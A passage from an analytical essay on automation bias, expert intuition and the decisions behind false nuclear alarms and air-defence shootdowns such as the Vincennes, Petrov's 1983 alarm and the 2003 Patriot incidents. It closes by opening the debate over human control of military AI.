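However, a better screen for one officer cannot correct a false report that reaches him by voice. Commanders combine reports from several subordinates, so the programme also tested ways of training teams to stay effective under stress. Seven years into the programme, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described plans for a final stage that would study displays and training together. A navy deciding what to buy needs that comparison, because good training might make up for a poor display, and a crew that has not learned to share information might gain little from a good one.

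### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied people monitoring a system with an automated aid. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it. In attack warning, an omission error could lead to a missed attack, and a commission error would mean accepting a false alarm.

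To test whether people become complacent during any long monitoring task, even without an automated aid, the researchers compared performance on the same task and events with and without one. According to *Automation*, a report from this research, having the aid caused people to miss events that it failed to flag. The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked.

The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people detect 90 per cent of events unaided, 95 per cent when the aid works and 60 per cent when it fails. The aid would then increase detections overall if it failed in fewer than one event in seven. But that average treats every event as equally important. If the aid were most likely to fail on an unfamiliar kind of attack, it could improve the average and still make the worst outcome more likely.

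Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This correlation may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. An air force therefore could not count on the same benefit from telling its crews they would answer for their mistakes.

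When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. Crews of warships and warning centres probably do the same. Recordings, where they exist, are therefore better evidence than what people remember seeing, and even an honest witness may explain a decision with reasons he did not have when he made it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Adding a second person does not provide independent confirmation if both people trust the same machine.

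Participants who had learned about automation bias made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. This is probably because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no prompt to check anything when the machine gives no warning. The lessons that the US Army added for Patriot crews after 2003, on questioning the computer's classifications, also dealt with commission errors.

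### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In 2022 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher now at Georgetown University, tested how people use advice from artificial intelligence in a military task. Their study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

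Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They learned to check the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice aircraft, they identified ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. The first five of these were fairly easy. In the other five, more of the aircraft was hidden, sometimes including one of the three features they had learned to check.

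After most of their answers, participants received a suggestion and could change their minds. The experimenters varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the suggestion was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, so they received no suggestion and their first answer stood.

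People changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew more were more careful. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with future army officers. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited at the US Military Academy at West Point completed it. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easy rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

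| Measure | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with an AI adviser | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Researchers call reluctance to use good automated advice "algorithm aversion", and in attack warning it could lead someone to dismiss a real attack.

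The figures of about 45 per cent are probably much too high. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each and had an AI adviser in about 44 per cent of them, so they had advice in roughly 519 rounds. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include those in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

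The public's results also need care because their practice score of 52 per cent was hardly better than chance, with only two possible answers. People who are guessing lose little by taking a machine's suggestion, so they can take it without trusting it much. However, the adjusted figures in the last row allow for practice scores, and the cadets still did better.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference. The cadets did know more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. But in the statistical model comparing the two groups, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about West Point may matter more, such as the kind of person who applies or a habit of sticking to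 a decision. The cadets changed their answers only about half as often as the public, which by itself would make them follow bad advice less often.

The cadets were also nearly twice as willing to change an answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested. The researchers take this as a sign of well-judged trust. Such trust would be sensible in most jobs, but it could not have helped in this experiment, because the experimenters decided at random whether each suggestion was right, whatever they said about the adviser. The same habit would have led Petrov to believe the alert he faced in 1983, which had the highest reliability rating.

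Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a real example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But Aegis made no identification. The crew misread its data, a different error that this experiment did not test. The experiment also did not test omission errors, since participants always answered before they received any advice.

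The European Leadership Network (2026), a security-policy group based in London, ran a workshop with conditions closer to a nuclear crisis. Participants, including military advisers, used a prototype simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The workshop was not a controlled experiment, so its results can suggest where bias might enter a decision but not how often it does.

### Fifteen minutes as president

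Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, put volunteers in the position of a US president who receives warning of a nuclear attack. Their virtual-reality simulation is called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's launch codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where both were visiting researchers, says they collected data from September to December 2021. The participants were Princeton students and people who worked on policy in Washington.

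The journalist Julian Borger tried the simulation and described it for the Guardian in *15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021). A siren sounds in the Oval Office and an officer leads the president to an underground room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. They are thought "with high confidence" to be heading for the United States, probably for its missile silos, and may kill two million Americans. The clock shows 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and a general explains that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the president has not decided by the time it reaches zero.

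A silent aide then lays out three options. The smallest strike would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the largest 30 to 45 million. Borger asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning, and his advisers could not rule it out. He rejected all three plans and ordered retaliation only if missiles landed.

Few others did the same. Kütt told Borger that most people had chosen an "escalatory option" and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner thought some had picked a plan just to end the experience. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later interview with Weiner, gives a lower figure. According to the summary by its host, Riles, two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, often despite warnings that the alarm might be false. The remaining third is more than "very few". The two statements may cover different groups, or people who postponed the decision, as Borger did,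 may have counted as responding in Kütt's statement and as not launching in Riles's.

According to a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the project's results "call into question" whether a president would decide rationally. The number of launches is weak evidence of irrationality, because the simulation ends before anyone learns whether the missiles are real and so has no right answer to judge decisions against. Someone who believed the warning and thought deterrence required a response could launch without making an error of reasoning.

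The designers' choices also pushed people towards launching. The siren kept sounding until the president thought to have it turned off, the national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the printed options were all strikes. Weiner and Kütt based the scenario on research that included interviews with former officials, so these features may be realistic. But they worked with Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and a team with other views might have included a calmer general. Weiner and Kütt have deposited transcripts of the sessions and of the interviews held afterwards (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), which other researchers could use to examine how much such details mattered.

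Weiner later tested the effect of the printed options in a survey experiment. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, some participants saw only the strike plans, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, and the increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the plan with the fewest deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, add that most people chose some form of retaliation when the option not to launch was not listed, even if they were deeply uneasy about it.

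This is better evidence against the assumption of a rational president, because refusing was possible in both versions and only the wording had changed. However, volunteers may have thought the rules required them to choose from the list, whereas a president knows that nobody can make him launch. Weiner replies that a president might forget this in a crisis. She wants officials to present "do not launch" as prominently as any strike. That would take little effort, so it is worth doing even if she is only partly right. A default of not launching offers less protection if the president thinks the only decision left is which plan to use.

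The list of options can also make a strike more attractive. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments in which 2,957 Americans considered an invented war with Iran. Participants first chose between continuing a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Later they saw all three options together. According to Scientific American, many who had at first rejected a strike then chose the one that would kill 100,000 because it looked better beside the larger one. Participants were not responding to a warning of attack, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people judge sensors, but they suggest that whoever writes a president's list of options influences the choice.

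### Can a warning officer learn to trust his instincts?

Klein admired the intuition of experts, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was best known for studying errors of judgment. They wrote *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) to find out where they disagreed, and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold.

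The first condition is a regular environment, with "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", as in firefighting and medicine. Outcomes can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best moves improve the chance of winning. The second condition is an opportunity to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people who lack the skill do not know they lack it.

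Missile-warning officers can meet both conditions for expert intuition in part of their work. Countries test missiles and launch satellites often, so officers get regular practice at recognising real launches and soon find out whether they were right. Equipment faults are less regular, because each may look nothing like the last, but someone who works on a system long enough learns how it tends to fail. Petrov had been improving his system's software, so there is some reason to call his doubts about it expert intuition.

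No officer has practised recognising a real nuclear attack, because every nuclear alarm so far has been false. Someone who had dismissed every American alarm of 1979 and 1980 without looking at the screen would have been right every time, so an officer who learns from experience alone may learn only to call alarms false.

Exercises can supply simulated attacks and immediate feedback, but they teach officers to recognise the attacks that the exercise designers imagined. Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed so few missiles, a reason that came from his training and that he had never been able to check against a real attack. Officers can therefore develop skill at telling when a sensor is misbehaving, but not at judging how an enemy would attack, however confident they feel.

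The same test gives a worse result for presidents, who would have to order a launch. They get no practice from false alarms that officers stop at a lower level, and a president who made the wrong choice might never get a chance to learn from it.

### From volunteers to trained crews

Training and selection make some difference, since the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice much better than other people their age. A survey of the public would overstate how readily such cadets accept a machine's advice. But the cadets were students identifying drawings in an online exercise, whereas Patriot crews had worked for months with a system they knew to be very accurate.

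Laboratory results may be too optimistic, because a fielded warning system may be right almost every time, while half of the types of advice in the aircraft experiment were wrong. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of research on automation bias found, according to Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system work a thousand times has more reason to trust it than a volunteer in an experiment does, and is less prepared for it to fail.

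Experiments can include noise, ambiguity and time pressure, but they don't put participants in mortal danger. It is hard to know how real danger would change the results. Pilots who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully, and a ship's crew under attack has good reason to feel accountable. But fear might also narrow the crew's attention to the reports that seem most urgent. The Navy's simulated combat information centre came closest to the real work because it tested officers in teams and on equipment like their own, but no lives depended on their decisions.

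Volunteers are probably a better substitute for presidents than for radar crews. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for a nuclear attack. Other presidents occasionally discussed the options with aides around a table, but more often sent someone in their place.

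## What separates the judgments that helped from those that harmed

Experimenters can change one condition at a time, but the real alarms and shootdowns differed from one another in many ways at once. The table compares eleven of them. Nobody fired in the first four. Each of the other seven led to deaths or the loss of an aircraft. The *Stark* is the only case in which the crew failed to recognise a real attack.

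| Case | Was the machine right? | Independent confirmation | What people expected | Default action | Who could still stop it | Cost of waiting if the attack was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD simulation, 1979 | No | Satellites and radars; used | No attack | Fighters and command aircraft prepare; no launch | Senior officers, then the president | Less time to save bombers and leaders |
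| NORAD chip fault, 1980 | No | Satellites and radars; used | No attack | Bomber crews start engines; no launch | Senior officers, then the president | Less time to save bombers and leaders |
| Petrov, 1983 | No | Radars, but too late for his report | No sudden attack, least of all a small one | Alarm probably goes up the chain; no launch | Three higher command posts, then the leaders | Small, if the plan was to absorb the attack first |
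| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes | Satellites showed no other launches; more tracking settled it | No rocket of that size | Alert goes up the chain; no launch | Several levels; how many became involved is disputed | Small; the rocket was alone and flying away |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | No; it confused two aircraft | A pilot saw flashing lights; ignored | A spy plane | Not known | Controllers on the ground | An intruder might escape |
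| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Yes | Radio challenge; sent too late | A harmless Iraqi flight | Hold fire | Nobody needed to; the crew did not act | 37 deaths |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Yes | Radar of the USS *Sides*; not used | An attack | Aircraft stays "assumed enemy"; firing needs the captain | The captain, and an admiral without his own data | Possible missile hit on the ship |
| Tornado, 2003 | No | IFF query; no reply | Missiles | Probably automatic fire | The crew, for about a minute | Possibly the crew's own lives |
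| F/A-18, 2003 | No | A second battery of the same type; not independent | Missiles | Fire once a launcher is ready | An officer at battalion headquarters | A missile might get through |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Direction wrong; height and speed right | Civil flight clearance; never reached the operator | Cruise missiles | Hold fire without permission | A coordination centre he could not reach | A missile might hit Tehran |
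| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Partly; some equipment had failed | Other ships in the group; poorly used | Drones and missiles | Firing needs the captain | The captain; other commanders reacted too late | Possible hit on the ship |

### Doubt, trust and expectation

Whether operators should have doubted their machines more varies from case to case. Doubt served Petrov well, and more of it could have saved the Tornado and the F/A-18. But the *Vincennes* crew needed to trust their radar data more, and the *Stark*'s crew had a correct track of the Mirage and did too little with it. In 1995 the Russian radar data were correct, so disbelieving them would not have helped the officers.

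In 1979 and 1980, the American officers rejected what one computer showed because they trusted other machines, the satellites and radars that contradicted it. To make such a judgment, operators have to know how each piece of equipment tends to fail. The Patriot crews had not learned this about their system, as Petrov had about his.

The right amount of trust also depends on the situation. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition flights outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one.

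Expectation fits the cases better. In almost every row of the table, people came to believe what they had expected, whether they turned out to be right or wrong. The Americans on duty in 1979 and 1980 expected no attack and concluded that there was none. Their expectation helped because it happened to be accurate. The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack and concluded that they were under one.

The *Vincennes* crew had based their expectations on a misleading sample. According to the Department of Defense, American ships issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft, and challenged seven F-14s in about the last two weeks. A crew that remembered those encounters would assume that an unknown aircraft was probably military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. The challenges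 also gave the crew little reason to expect even a military aircraft to attack, because the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship was on 2 February, before any of these challenges.

### Confirmation that reaches the person deciding

Independent confirmation separates the cases more clearly. The officers of 1979, 1980 and 1995 used evidence from a second source or from further tracking. In the shootdowns, the second source was missing, shared the first one's error, or did not influence the person who gave the order.

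Petrov is the exception, since no radar could have helped him in the first five minutes. He relied on the small number of missiles reported and on what he knew about the software. A person can therefore judge well without a second sensor, but Petrov was unusually well qualified.

Sometimes the evidence was nearby but did not reach the person who needed it in time. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, electronics specialists aboard the *Sides* had correctly identified the airliner's commercial transponder, but their captain did not learn this until minutes after the aircraft fell. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery in Iraq could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion.

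This explanation relies partly on hindsight. An investigator who knows that an aircraft was harmless can nearly always find a check that would have shown it, and may forget how many other checks looked equally promising at the time. The explanation is more convincing when someone had the right answer before the missile was fired, as the specialists on the *Sides* did.

Some nuclear states may lack a second type of sensor to check a warning against. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's warning system probably lacks one, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. They expect China to look for technical remedies, because political or regulatory safeguards could slow its response.

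### How much a second report is worth

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 evaluations of possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, none of which concerned a real attack. Under the statistical "rule of three", an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*, which here is about 2 per cent. If each evaluation had a 2 per cent chance of concerning a real attack, the chance of 147 without one would be 0.98¹⁴⁷, or about 5 per cent, and a higher rate would make that record even less likely.

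The real share was almost certainly much lower than the 2 per cent ceiling. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. Even at 43 a year, there would have been about 300 conferences without an attack, which lowers the ceiling to 1 per cent.

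At the cautious figure of 2 per cent, 200 out of 10,000 alarms would be real. In this example, a second, independent sensor would detect 95 per cent of real attacks and stay silent in 99 per cent of false alarms. A colleague in place of the sensor, who has heard about the alarm and expects an attack, would agree with 95 per cent of the real alarms but also with 90 per cent of the false ones.

| What happens next | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
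|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor is silent | 10 | 9,702 | 0.1% |
| Second sensor also detects missiles | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| Expectant colleague agrees | 190 | 8,820 | 2.1% |
| Expectant colleague disagrees | 10 | 980 | 1.0% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the odds before the new evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears in real attacks divided by how often it appears in false alarms. Odds of 1 to 49, multiplied by 0.05/0.99, become about 1 to 970. The colleague's agreement has a ratio of 0.95/0.90, which is close to one, so it barely changes the odds.

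Disagreement carries more weight when it comes from someone who was inclined to agree. On the *Vincennes*, the officer who suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight was disagreeing with everyone else in the room. His remark deserved more attention than another person saying "F-14".

NORAD's rules once allowed an expectation of attack to count as confirmation. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning advance information about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, the intelligence would already have been positive, so a single faulty sensor could have produced a high-confidence warning.

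Officers can reasonably think an attack more likely in a crisis, but that makes false alarms look more credible too. If a crisis raised the share of real alarms from 2 to 10 per cent, a working second sensor that detected nothing would still reduce the chance of an attack to about 0.6 per cent. Under the rule Blair describes, officers could have reported high confidence without any data from that sensor.

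Soviet intelligence had a similar problem. Operation RYaN, which began in 1981, collected signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Chatham House describes its reports as often inflated and inaccurate, and says they increased demand for more reports of the same kind. They would have been poor confirmation of a satellite alarm because they reflected the fear of an attack.

The absence of a detection is useful evidence against an attack only if the sensor works and has had time to detect one. In November 1979, the officers knew that their radars and satellites were operating normally. In a crisis, however, NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

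These percentages are less certain than they look. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that there may be very little evidence for such probabilities. The colleague's figures are invented, and nobody can measure how a warning system performs in a real nuclear attack. But the comparison between an independent report and one from someone who already expects an attack does not depend on the exact numbers.

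### Time and the cost of waiting

Shortage of time explains only part of the difference. The officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command needed about 60 seconds to notice the contradictions in November 1979. Captain Rogers had almost four minutes after he first heard of the aircraft. The *Stark*'s crew had eleven minutes from their own first detection, and had been receiving reports from another aircraft for much longer, yet they did worse than Rogers or the officers in 1979.

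The outcome depended on whether a useful check fitted into the time available. The American officers had the sensor readings on the same boards as the false missile counts. Rogers could have asked for the altitude again in a few seconds, but he could not have sent an aircraft to look. General Crist thought Rogers had, in practice, less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats occupied him until the aircraft was close.

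Some warnings would leave no time for any check. Barrett and colleagues use estimates of how long a president would have to decide after an attack is detected and the warning communicated. Under a launch-on-warning policy, the best guess for an American president facing land-based missiles is about 20 minutes, which is more generous than most estimates. For submarine-launched missiles it is a little over three minutes, and for a Russian president it is effectively zero.

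Nearly all the cases fit the explanation that people judged warnings better when waiting was less dangerous. In 1995 the Russian officers could watch one rocket fly north at relatively little risk, but an air-defence crew who wait may be the first to die if they are wrong. That fear can cause mistakes on both sides of the same encounter. In a third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot in 2003, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery in the belief that it was an enemy missile system.

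The nuclear officers usually had both better confirmation and more reason to wait, while the air-defence crews had neither, so the eleven cases cannot show which advantage mattered more. The aircraft was not approaching the *Sides*, and the ship's captain stayed calm although his own specialists' identification had not reached him. This is slight evidence that the lower risk of waiting made a difference by itself.

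### The threshold for acting

How sure should someone be before acting on a warning? Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Acting on a false alarm has a cost, C(false alarm), and failing to act on a real attack has another, C(miss). The average cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and the average cost of not acting is *p* × C(miss). Acting is better once the second exceeds the first, which happens when *p* rises above

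*p\** = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies the same kind of reasoning to war with a likelihood-ratio test that combines the prior probability of an attack with the rates of detection and false alarm.

For a ship's captain, we assume that missing a real attack would kill 37 people, as it did on the *Stark*, and we count every life equally. An F-14 carries two people, and the Iranian airliner carried 290. The harm figures in the last three rows are invented, and only their ratio matters.

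| Decision | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the attack is real and nobody acts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain fires, sure that the aircraft is an F-14 | 2 | 37 | 5% |
| Captain fires; if harmless, one chance in ten that it is an airliner | 31 | 37 | 45% |
| Captain fires; if harmless, it must be an airliner | 290 | 37 | 89% |
| Bomber crews start their engines | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
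| Nuclear duty officer confirms an attack | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| President launches on warning | 100 | 1 | 99% |

The "F-14" label on the *Vincennes* therefore made an attack seem more likely and a mistake seem much less deadly, because shooting down a harmless fighter would kill two people. Even a one-in-ten chance that the aircraft was an airliner should have raised the threshold for firing from 5 to 45 per cent. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft exactly as he would an F-14. On these figures that is wrong, since an unidentified aircraft might be full of passengers.

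A captain may reasonably give extra weight to the lives of his crew. If he valued each of them ten times as highly as a stranger's, the probability of attack needed to justify firing on a contact that might instead be an airliner would fall from 89 to 44 per cent. He would still need much better evidence than he would for a fighter.

A nuclear duty officer faces a different balance of risks from a ship's captain, who may be hit before he can correct a mistaken decision to hold fire. An officer who wrongly confirms an attack may help to start a war that kills millions. If he dismisses a real one, radar may reveal the mistake a quarter of an hour later, and surviving submarines can still retaliate. If the chance of attack was 2 per cent beforehand, even two sensors that agreed would raise it only to 66 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in the table.

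The threshold for launching should stay high unless waiting would leave no way to retaliate at all. Supporters of prompt launch would give much more weight to the harm of missing a real attack, because the country could lose all its land-based missiles and an enemy who expected hesitation might be more willing to attack. Those dangers are real, but retaliation would not save the people whom the incoming warheads were about to kill.

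The formula also explains why bomber crews could sensibly start their engines on a warning that nobody would have launched weapons on. An unnecessary engine start does little harm, as long as the other side does not mistake it for preparation to attack. Problems arise when a seemingly harmless step leads directly to a dangerous one, as when the order to ready the Patriot launchers caused a missile to be fired at the F/A-18.

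#### Acting now or a minute later

Most people in these cases were choosing between acting now and acting a little later, so the relevant harm was the extra harm a delay would cause. If waiting adds no harm and may expose a false alarm, there is no reason to act at once, however likely the attack seems.

Waiting became more dangerous for the *Vincennes* as the aircraft approached. American officers thought an F-14 might carry a Maverick missile, which has a range of up to 13 nautical miles but requires the pilot to keep the target in sight. The ship's weather data put visibility at 8 to 10 miles, so a pilot would probably have had to come within 10 miles to use that weapon. Waiting until then was fairly safe. Rogers fired at about that distance, after using most of this safer period without getting better information.

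His standing orders also listed steps between a radio warning and an attack, including flares, searchlights and warning shots. These steps require much less justification than firing at the aircraft, but they still carry risk. On 8 June 1988, the USS *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

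#### When another level helps

If someone higher up can correct a mistake, a false report does less harm, so an officer needs less certainty to pass on a warning. But this is safe only if the next person checks it. In 1995 the general on duty reportedly passed the Norwegian alert upwards to avoid blame for a disaster. If everyone reasons that way, an alarm can reach the top without anyone having judged whether it is real.

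An extra level also needs its own information. Rear Admiral Less approved the *Vincennes*'s plan to fire, but like the expectant colleague in the earlier example, he knew only what the ship had told him. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that analysts who examine a signal may end up less certain than they were before. The next level can use that doubt only if the analysts report it, as the Russian radar crew did when they called the rocket unidentified.

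Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack is under way from the job of responding to it. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, but nobody they asked disagreed with them. Comparing NORAD's officers with Rogers supports their recommendation. The officers could assess a warning without having to decide whether to fire, while Rogers had to do both during a gun battle.

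### Would always disbelieving have worked as well?

The main objection to drawing lessons from the nuclear cases is that every alarm was false. An officer who always reported "no attack" without checking anything would have had a perfect record. In the worked example, the second sensor wrongly indicates an attack in 1 per cent of false alarms, so an officer who relied on it would do slightly worse on false alarms alone.

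There are too few successes to answer this objection by counting them. Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the probability that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm that reached them. They began by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods they counted one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, and one alarm without a launch lowers the average only to one third. They had no cases for a crisis, so they left that estimate at one half. These figures reflect the lack of data more than the actual danger. If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no relevant cases for calm periods either.

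A better reply is to ask whether the officers' reasoning would have led them to a different answer in a real attack. In June 1980 it would have, because satellites and radars would have detected the missiles. On the assumed figures, an officer who followed the second sensor would recognise 95 of 100 real attacks, and one who always disbelieved warnings would recognise none. Petrov's reasoning does less well on this test. He would probably have believed a warning of hundreds of missiles but might have dismissed a small real attack.

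The American officers also prepared for the possibility that the alarms were real, readying fighters in 1979 and bombers in 1980. Harold Brown knew that repeated false alarms might make people less willing to respond, and he wrote in his Department of Defense memorandum to Carter that he was determined not to let them "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

The air-defence record includes real attacks, while the nuclear record does not. The *Stark*'s crew missed one, and Patriot crews in 2003 engaged nine. Always disbelieving warnings would have failed badly in both cases. The record shows that people can recognise real attacks, but these crews did a different job with different equipment, so it doesn't show how well nuclear officers would do it.

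One could also accept part of the objection. If launching nuclear weapons requires 99 per cent certainty of an attack, and sensors alone can almost never provide it, then refusing to launch on sensor data may be the best policy. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh modelled the American warning system and found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under launch under attack. In that case, procedures that let leaders wait deserve much of the credit for the safe outcomes. But disbelieving warnings is a poor rule for less drastic steps, such as preparing bombers or moving a president to safety, because failing to take them in a real attack does far more harm than taking them in a false alarm.

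### Outcome bias and the decisions nobody studied

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person deciding could not have known. In the battle of April 1988, the USS *Wainwright* fired at an aircraft that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching, and the *Vincennes* did the same in July. The first aircraft was an Iranian F-4 and the second was an airliner. The two captains' decisions look much more alike if we set aside what they hit, although the *Vincennes* crew also made errors with their data.

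A judgment can also turn out well despite weak reasoning. In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union raised the alert of some of its forces. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity but advised his commander not to respond in kind because there was too little evidence to justify it. Chatham House credits this decision with helping to calm the crisis. But Perroots later wrote that, had he known the full extent of the Soviet alert, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." With more accurate information, he might have given worse advice.

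Criticism that appears after a disaster needs the same caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported that Commander David Carlson of the *Sides* wrote of the *Vincennes* that restraint "was not her long suit". He said he had formed this impression during the month before the shootdown, and he may well have, but he published it when everyone knew that 290 people had died.

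The cases are also an unusual sample, because investigators rarely write at length about encounters that end without a shootdown. The day before the *Vincennes* fired, the crew of the USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14 that they thought might be a threat. They had the same reasons to fear an attack as the *Vincennes* crew, but the encounter takes up only one sentence in the Department of Defense report. The 150 challenges of the previous month also ended without a shootdown. Expecting an attack cannot have been enough to cause a shootdown, since crews expected an attack on many occasions when they held their fire.

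For nuclear alarms, the opposite kind of case is missing. If officers had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, few historians might have survived to study it. The surviving record would therefore look reassuring whether the officers had been skilful or lucky.

Researchers therefore cannot calculate from these cases how often human judgment fails, but they can establish how a particular mistake happened and what would have stopped it. The *Vincennes* and the *Sides* are especially useful to compare because their crews tracked the same aircraft in the same few minutes, so neither the airliner's behaviour nor hindsight can explain why only the *Vincennes* fired. The two captains faced different risks if they waited, and their crews gave them different information.

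## How these cases are used in arguments about human control of AI and automated weapons

Writers on military AI use these cases to support opposite conclusions. Those who think a person must be able to reject a machine's warning usually cite Petrov. Those who worry more about human error can cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew misread accurate data. Defenders of automatic weapons add that some missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

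### The argument for a human veto

Chatham House uses the 1983 alarm to argue that programmers cannot anticipate everything, and that software that works in the conditions it was trained for may fail in others. Sunlight had probably affected the satellites in a way their designers had not foreseen. Petrov later told TIME magazine, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms." Chatham House argues that a person who knows the system can notice that something is wrong and ask whether the supposed attack makes strategic sense. It considers further automation of nuclear command inevitable, so it wants states to keep people overseeing the machines.

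Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also uses Petrov's case in his book *Army of None* (2018). He emphasises that Petrov understood what a mistaken report could lead to, while a machine in his place would have followed its programming. This fits Petrov's own account, in which he had resolved never to start a world war. But designers could also allow for the stakes by programming a machine to report an attack only when one was almost certain.

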